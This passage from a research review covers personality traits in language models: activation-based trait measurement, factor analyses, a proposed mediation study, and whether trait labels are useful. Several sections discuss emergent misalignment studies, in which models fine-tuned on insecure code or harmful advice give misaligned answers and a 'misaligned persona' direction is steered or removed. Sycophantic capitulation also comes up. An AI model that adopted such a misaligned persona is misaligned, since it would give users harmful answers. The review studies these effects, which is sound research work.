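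Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023) gives a reason such a self might form. Language models at that time had no tight loop between acting and seeing the effects of their actions, and closing the loop could make them more self-aware. Reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks now provides such a loop. Kulveit thinks this gives a model one central "I", as people have, while leaving it able to play other parts. If so, models with more of this training should have default traits that are more consistent and harder to override with a prompt.

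Another proposal is that a model has a temperament but not a personality. On this view, the model is like a genome, and its long-running conversations are like identical twins, who develop differently from the same start. A persona vector would then change which personalities are likely to develop, and short tests would reveal little about how an agent behaves after weeks of work. This needn't conflict with persona selection, since a temperament is much like a prior over characters, and a personality is the character a particular conversation settles into.

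### Has anyone observed the updating?

To observe the updating directly, researchers would have to measure the weight a network gives to each of several characters before and after training on an example, and check that each weight changed in proportion to how likely the example was under that character. No one seems to have done this.

The closest evidence is mostly about prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence for a persona and steering as a change in the persona's prior probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a persona start at 1 to 1,000 and each example triples them. The persona's probability is then about 20% after five examples, 69% after seven and 95% after nine, so behaviour should change suddenly. Steering that multiplied the starting odds by nine would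 make the change happen two examples earlier. The paper tested predictions of this kind on five types of persona.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how well a model predicted text that it had earlier written in character. Without the role prompt, it predicted the opening words much worse than a model with the prompt did, but the gap shrank over several dozen tokens. The paper interprets this as the network gradually switching from the Assistant to the role, but calls that interpretation speculative. A network that was only adapting to the style of the text would also get better at predicting it.

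*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a persona inside and outside the situations they were trained on. After a standard transformation, the two rates were often linearly related. A single quantity could therefore determine both rates, but it need not be a belief about a character.

Nadaf found that, at the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the same code presented as educational, as the theory predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and on a scale-free measure, ordinary chat data pushed harder than either kind of code. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. So this model's behaviour didn't show the contrast that persona selection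 explains best.

Several findings would be stronger evidence against the theory. One would be that training regularly produced combinations of traits that are rare among characters in the pre-training data. Another would be that documents that change what a behaviour implies about a person had no effect on how the behaviour spreads. A third would be that the behaviour spread just as widely when the network couldn't represent what kind of character is speaking.

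In Han and colleagues' experiments, an agreeable persona changed self-reports on personality questionnaires but hardly affected sycophancy. This is awkward for the view that the network infers a character, because an agreeable character should act agreeably as well as describe itself that way. The network might instead have inferred someone who only talks like an agreeable person, but that explains the result only if researchers can predict from the prompt alone when a character's words and actions will differ.

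## How can trait measurement and mechanistic explanation be combined?

Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire score what produced the answers, or from a successful steering experiment whether the model normally relies on the direction they steered along. Each method could supply some of what the other lacks, and several research groups have tried to combine them since 2024.

### Reading a trait off the activations

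The most direct approach is to skip the questionnaire and measure the trait inside the network. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, have a model answer open questions under three prompts. For extraversion, one prompt asks for outgoing behaviour, one for reserved behaviour, and one is neutral. A second model rates the outgoing and reserved answers from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculate how far the neutral activations lie along the trait direction v, which runs from the reserved activations to the outgoing ones:

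position = ((mean h, neutral) − (mean h, reserved)) · v / (v · v),

trait estimate = reserved rating + position × (outgoing rating − reserved rating).

In an invented example, v is (4, 0) and the neutral activations differ from the reserved ones by (1.6, 3). The position is 6.4/16 = 0.4. If reserved answers are rated 10 and outgoing ones 90, the estimate is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Ma and colleagues tried this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They repeated each method with ten sets of prompts to see how much the scores depended on wording. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B.

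| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judge's rating of open answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The activation method was the most stable, but the comparison with questionnaires isn't quite fair. In the first comparison, Ma and colleagues reworded the questionnaire items, but swapped in different open questions for the activation method. In the second, they added a line of role-play to the questionnaires, but rewrote only the outgoing and reserved prompts for the activation method, leaving the neutral behaviour they wanted to measure undisturbed.

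Ma and colleagues also didn't test whether the estimates predict what a model does. The closest thing to such a test is the judge's rating of the model's open answers, which sometimes disagrees with the estimate. Llama-3-8B's neuroticism was 32 according to its activations and 12 according to the judge. The method assumes that the ratings rise in a straight line as the activations move from one end of the scale to the other. The same judge supplied both ends, so the disagreement suggests that this assumption is probably wrong. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the two ends. In the invented example, the second coordinate of the neutral activations had no effect on the estimate.

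One clear advantage of the method is that the model never picks a number on a rating scale, so its response bias can't affect the estimate.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) proposes a human standard of comparison for measurements of this kind. It extracts trait directions from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct one at a time and finds that they relate to each other much as traits do in millions of human ratings. The two main dimensions are social and intellectual. Researchers could place a model's writing in this space instead of asking the model to describe itself. But the match only shows that the network has learned how people group traits.

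### Factors from the model itself

A more stable measure of extraversion isn't much use if extraversion is the wrong thing to measure. In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find trait dimensions without a questionnaire. They showed models personal stories and calculated the probability that the models assigned to each of 100 adjectives, such as "energetic" or "bashful", as a description of the writer. Five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance in these probabilities, and each matched a different Big Five trait.

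GPT-4 had written the stories with instructions to show particular Big Five traits, so the five dimensions were largely in the stories already. This result is therefore not an independent rediscovery of the Big Five. The adjectives also described the authors rather than the model reading about them.

*Persona Cartography*, the source of the Big Five adapters, relied on the model's own conversations to produce variation in its answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct held 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user, who had one of 25 characters and followed one of 100 scripts. The researchers then added each of their questionnaire's 72 two-choice questions separately to the end of every conversation. A factor analysis of the answers gave four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about claiming to know things).

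Cronbach's alpha for the four factors was between .72 and .87. The factors replicated only partly in other models, and when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questionnaire instead. The researchers trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variance, and another to lower it. The adapter for raising initiative worked, while the one for lowering it had a weaker and less specific effect. Both lowered epistemic caution. If caution depended on initiative, the two adapters should have moved it in opposite directions, so the drop in caution looks more like a side effect of the training.

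The "respondents" here are conversations with a single model, so the factors describe how its answers vary between conversations and may not describe how models differ. The transcript is also in the model's context when it answers. After a conversation with a rude user, it might give low answers on tone because the whole exchange was unpleasant.

Contreras's five factors, which came from using 25 models as respondents, are more stable. When Contreras divided the repeated answers into two halves, each factor's congruence between the halves was at least .957. None of the factors correlated reliably with a Big Five trait. However, the number five was partly Contreras's choice after comparing solutions with five to nine factors, and the five-factor model fitted the full pattern of answers poorly. Leaving out OpenAI's four models reduced the congruence for verbosity to .611.

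The two lists may overlap, since initiative sounds rather like the opposite of Contreras's deference, but nobody seems to have given both questionnaires to the same models. *The Assistant Axis* avoided self-report by running a principal component analysis on the directions for 240 traits. This finds the main dimensions of a model's trait space, but only those that combine traits on the researchers' list.

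Neither questionnaire's model-native factors have yet been shown to predict behaviour well. Contreras's factors barely correlate with people's ratings of the models. In *Persona Cartography*, the evidence that the initiative adapters worked consists of factor scores, which come from the same kind of questionnaire that defined initiative.

### Building a trait into a model

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, give a language model a latent variable instead of searching for one, in order to simulate survey respondents. They took the answers of 15,775 people to the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and summarised each person by five factor scores, one for each Big Five trait. They then froze the model and trained a small addition to it that turns the five scores into extra input and adjustments to some of the layers. The training used 30 of the items, teaching the model to answer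 them as each person had, and left the other 20 for testing.

Milano and Marocco created each new respondent by drawing five scores from the human distribution and sampling an answer to each item. They then compared the factors in the simulated answers with those in real people's answers, using congruence (.85 is the usual minimum). These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Source of the answers | 20 untrained items | A different questionnaire (BFI-2) |
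|---|---|---|
| Model without any trait information | .28 | .23 |
| Model with the trait scores written in the prompt | .50 | .63 |
| Model with the trained addition | .84 | .80 |
| One half of the human sample, compared with the other | .99 | .98 |

The trained addition does much better than a prompt, but Qwen2.5-1.5B is a very small model. Larger models are much better at answering in character, so the gap may be smaller for them.

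Milano and Marocco also gave the simulated respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. On average, the pattern of correlations with the Big Five had a correlation of .87 with the published human pattern. This was only slightly higher than the .82 they got from a crude rule that desirable qualities go together and neuroticism goes with undesirable ones.

A regression on all five traits at once is more convincing, because a general preference for desirable answers can't single out one trait. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit, and extraversion of leadership, in all ten trained versions. For procrastination and self-esteem, the expected trait was the strongest predictor in only six and five versions, respectively. Some of the general preference remained in the simulated respondents, whose openness correlated .37 with grit, compared with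 .08 in people.

The test is also partly circular, because the five scores come from all 50 items, including the 20 in the test, and the researchers supplied the correlations between the traits. They haven't tested whether the scores affect anything the model writes freely.

This model is useful for explaining trait scores because we know what causes its answers. A researcher can raise one respondent's extraversion score, keep everything else the same and see which answers change. Respondents with the same five scores differ only by chance. The common-cause theory of traits is true of this model, but only because someone built it that way. We can't use the model to explain why an ordinary chatbot scores high on agreeableness, but it could be a good place to try out methods. If a probe or a steering experiment can't find the cause in a model where researchers put it there, it probably won't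 find one in Claude or ChatGPT.

### A combined design

None of these attempts connects a trait score with a belief. The axiom "My mistakes cannot be undone" can illustrate how one might do so.

The study would start with a questionnaire that has as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. This corrects for response bias but not for flattering answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* addresses those with a graded forced-choice Big Five questionnaire, in which a respondent indicates how strongly it prefers one statement to another. If both statements are equally flattering, choosing either one doesn't make the respondent look better.

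The next step is to choose a behavioural criterion, such as how often the model checks its work before it deletes a file. The model should do this task in a separate conversation, to rule out priming. The researchers also need respondents that differ from one another. One practical way to get them is to train a single adapter on 100 characters, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) does. The paper then measures self-reports with 24 prompts and actual choices with 16 decisions.

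The researchers would then specify a candidate belief and a candidate internal state. They could measure the belief with questions that have no obvious connection to personality, such as how likely it is that someone can recover a deleted file or recall a sent email. The internal state might be a neuroticism direction, which they should extract from ordinary writing so that it doesn't simply encode answers to the questionnaire.

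Next, they would intervene on the belief and the neuroticism direction separately. They would train the belief into one copy of the model, using documents that never show worry or caution, and train a control copy on similar documents about something else. In a third copy, without this additional training, they would shift the activations along the neuroticism direction.

Before looking at any results, researchers would write down a prediction for every item. For example, they might predict that the belief would increase worrying and checking, while the direction would increase worrying and irritability.

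| Step | Closest published work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the questionnaire for response bias | Meyer and colleagues | A correction for flattering answers |
| Measure behaviour in separate conversations | *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | A Big Five score that predicts the behaviour |
| Train in a belief without showing the behaviour | Hao and Ho | A trait questionnaire after the training |
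| Find an internal state and steer it | Zhang and colleagues | A candidate belief |
| Intervene on both | The study of first-person reactions | Training on the belief itself instead of on reactions |
| Predict the change in each questionnaire item | None found | The whole step |

Researchers have carried out most of the steps, but in different models and for different purposes. No published study seems to have combined them for a single trait, or used a belief to predict how the answer to each item on a trait questionnaire would change.

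### How much of the effect runs through the direction?

The two interventions can also show whether the belief works by way of the trait direction, which is a question about mediation. Suppose that the researchers get these invented neuroticism scores:

| Model | Neuroticism direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Left alone | 2.4 |
| With the belief | Left alone | 3.2 |
| With the belief | Held at the original model's level | 2.7 |

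To hold the direction fixed, they give both models the same item, measure how far each model's activations lie along the direction, and correct the difference:

new h = h + (p₀ − p)u,

where u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, p is the position of the model with the belief, and p₀ is the position of the original model. Everything else in the activations stays as it was. Then

total effect of the belief = 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8,

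effect with the direction held fixed = 2.7 − 2.4 = 0.3,

effect through the direction = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

About 63% of the belief's effect therefore runs through the neuroticism direction. The other 0.3 gets to the answers in some other way.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to study bias, and includes another measurement that would be useful here. Researchers would take the original model, without the belief, and shift its activations along the direction to their level in the model with the belief. If the effects of the two routes simply add up, the score should rise by 0.5, to 2.9. If it rises only to 2.5, the direction does little unless the belief is also present, and crediting the direction with the whole 0.5 would be misleading.

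In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. Steering the model towards higher confidence made it decline less often. In a mediation analysis, about 67% of this effect came from a change in the model's confidence and about 26% from a change in the rule it used to turn confidence into a decision.

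The large share for confidence isn't very surprising, because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, which largely determine which option the model picks. A trait study would have the same problem if its "trait direction" only made "4" and "5" more probable, so the intermediate state has to be something other than the answer itself.

In a study of emergent misalignment, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) came close to the calculation above, but they removed a direction entirely instead of returning it to its level before training. A version of Qwen2.5-32B that they had trained on openly harmful advice gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. Removing a "misaligned persona" direction from its activations reduced this to 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Roughly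 half of the misalignment thus seems to have depended on the persona direction.

### What would invalidate the inference?

Holding a direction fixed might just damage the model. If a damaged model answers regardless of the items' content, its forward and reverse means will be equal and its trait estimate will be 3, the middle of the scale. In the example, such damage could explain a fall from 3.2 to 3.0, but not a fall to 2.7. If the belief had raised the score from 3.0 to 3.8, damage alone could explain a fall back to 3.3.

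Random directions are one check on this. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies a direction for giving in, adds another by removing the direction from a model in which it had failed an earlier test. If behaviour changes there too, the intervention is disturbing the model in some general way. Removing the direction can also change the model's first answer to a question, so the comparison includes only questions the model got right both with and without the intervention.

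Parallel routes are harder to deal with. If a second direction had the same effect as the neuroticism direction and compensated when researchers blocked it, the calculation would underestimate the neuroticism direction's contribution. It would overestimate that contribution if the neuroticism direction overlapped with another, such as a direction for caution, because holding one fixed would partly block the other. The remaining 0.3 could also run through states that the researchers didn't consider, rather than coming directly from the belief.

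The timing of the intervention also matters. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to about 28%, and from about 24% to about 50% in a smaller model. They conclude that the persona was only one part of what the model learned from this data. Another possible explanation is the reverse of Anthropic's "vaccine". Training may have pushed the model harder towards the persona to overcome the steering, and the extra push could have remained once the steering stopped. Either way, researchers who want to know what a trained model relies on should hold the direction fixed after training rather than during it.

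The route can even depend on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with an adapter, it moved towards the persona direction and gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. A belief that works through a neuroticism direction in an adapter might therefore take another route in a model with all its weights trained.

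### Are trait labels worth keeping?

Suppose such a study found that a model's neuroticism score depended on two beliefs and five unrelated directions. Would it still make sense to talk about neuroticism?

One view is that a trait score would still be useful even if it had several internal causes, because a useful prediction doesn't require a single cause. A car's reliability rating helps a buyer even though brakes and gearboxes fail for different reasons. Similarly, someone choosing a chatbot for a crisis line wants to know whether it will stay calm, and doesn't need to know which directions in its activations keep it calm. Trait labels also allow comparisons between models, whereas a direction found in Llama has no obvious counterpart in Claude.

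*Personality Latents* (2026) gives this view limited support. Its method learns a compact representation of each person from their writing, without personality labels. Probes could then recover all four dimensions of the Myers-Briggs typology (a popular but scientifically weaker alternative to the Big Five) better than chance. For example, given one "thinking" and one "feeling" person, the probe ranked them correctly 74% of the time. But none of the ten dimensions along which people differed most correlated significantly with any of the four Myers-Briggs dimensions. A researcher who started from the representation, rather than looking for these traits, would probably have chosen other labels.

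The opposite view is that trait labels are placeholders that we should drop once we know the mechanisms. Doctors once treated dropsy as a disease. They now distinguish swelling caused by heart failure from swelling caused by kidney disease, because the two need different treatment. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes a mechanism that could similarly replace a label. A model gathers clues about the character it should play, combines them into a stable intention, and turns the intention into words. It drifts out of character when the requested personality is present but too weak to overcome the default Assistant. A developer who knew only that the model was "inconsistent" wouldn't know which stage to fix.

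Drake and Eberstadt's results also support this view. Blocking the persona direction during training reduced misalignment from insecure code, but steering the model away from the persona worsened misalignment from bad medical advice. A developer who knew only that both models were misaligned could easily choose the wrong remedy.

Still, it's too early to drop trait labels altogether. Nobody can yet use a list of an agent's internal directions to predict how it will behave over a week of work. Most of those directions also come from trait labels, and a mechanistic explanation needs a description of the behaviour it explains.

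The case for dropping the Big Five in particular is much stronger, at least for default chatbots. In Zierahn and colleagues' data, these traits hardly distinguish between models, so the scores would give users little help in choosing one. Labels based on behavior, such as how often a model checks its work or gives in to a user, seem more likely to be worth keeping.

The two views also lead to different predictions about how a model will change with further training. If neuroticism is a good label, training a model to worry less should also make it less irritable, even in situations the training didn't cover. If the label covers several unrelated mechanisms, worry could fall while irritability stays the same. In that case, the trait score might still describe the original model well, but developers would need to know the mechanisms to predict the effects of further training.
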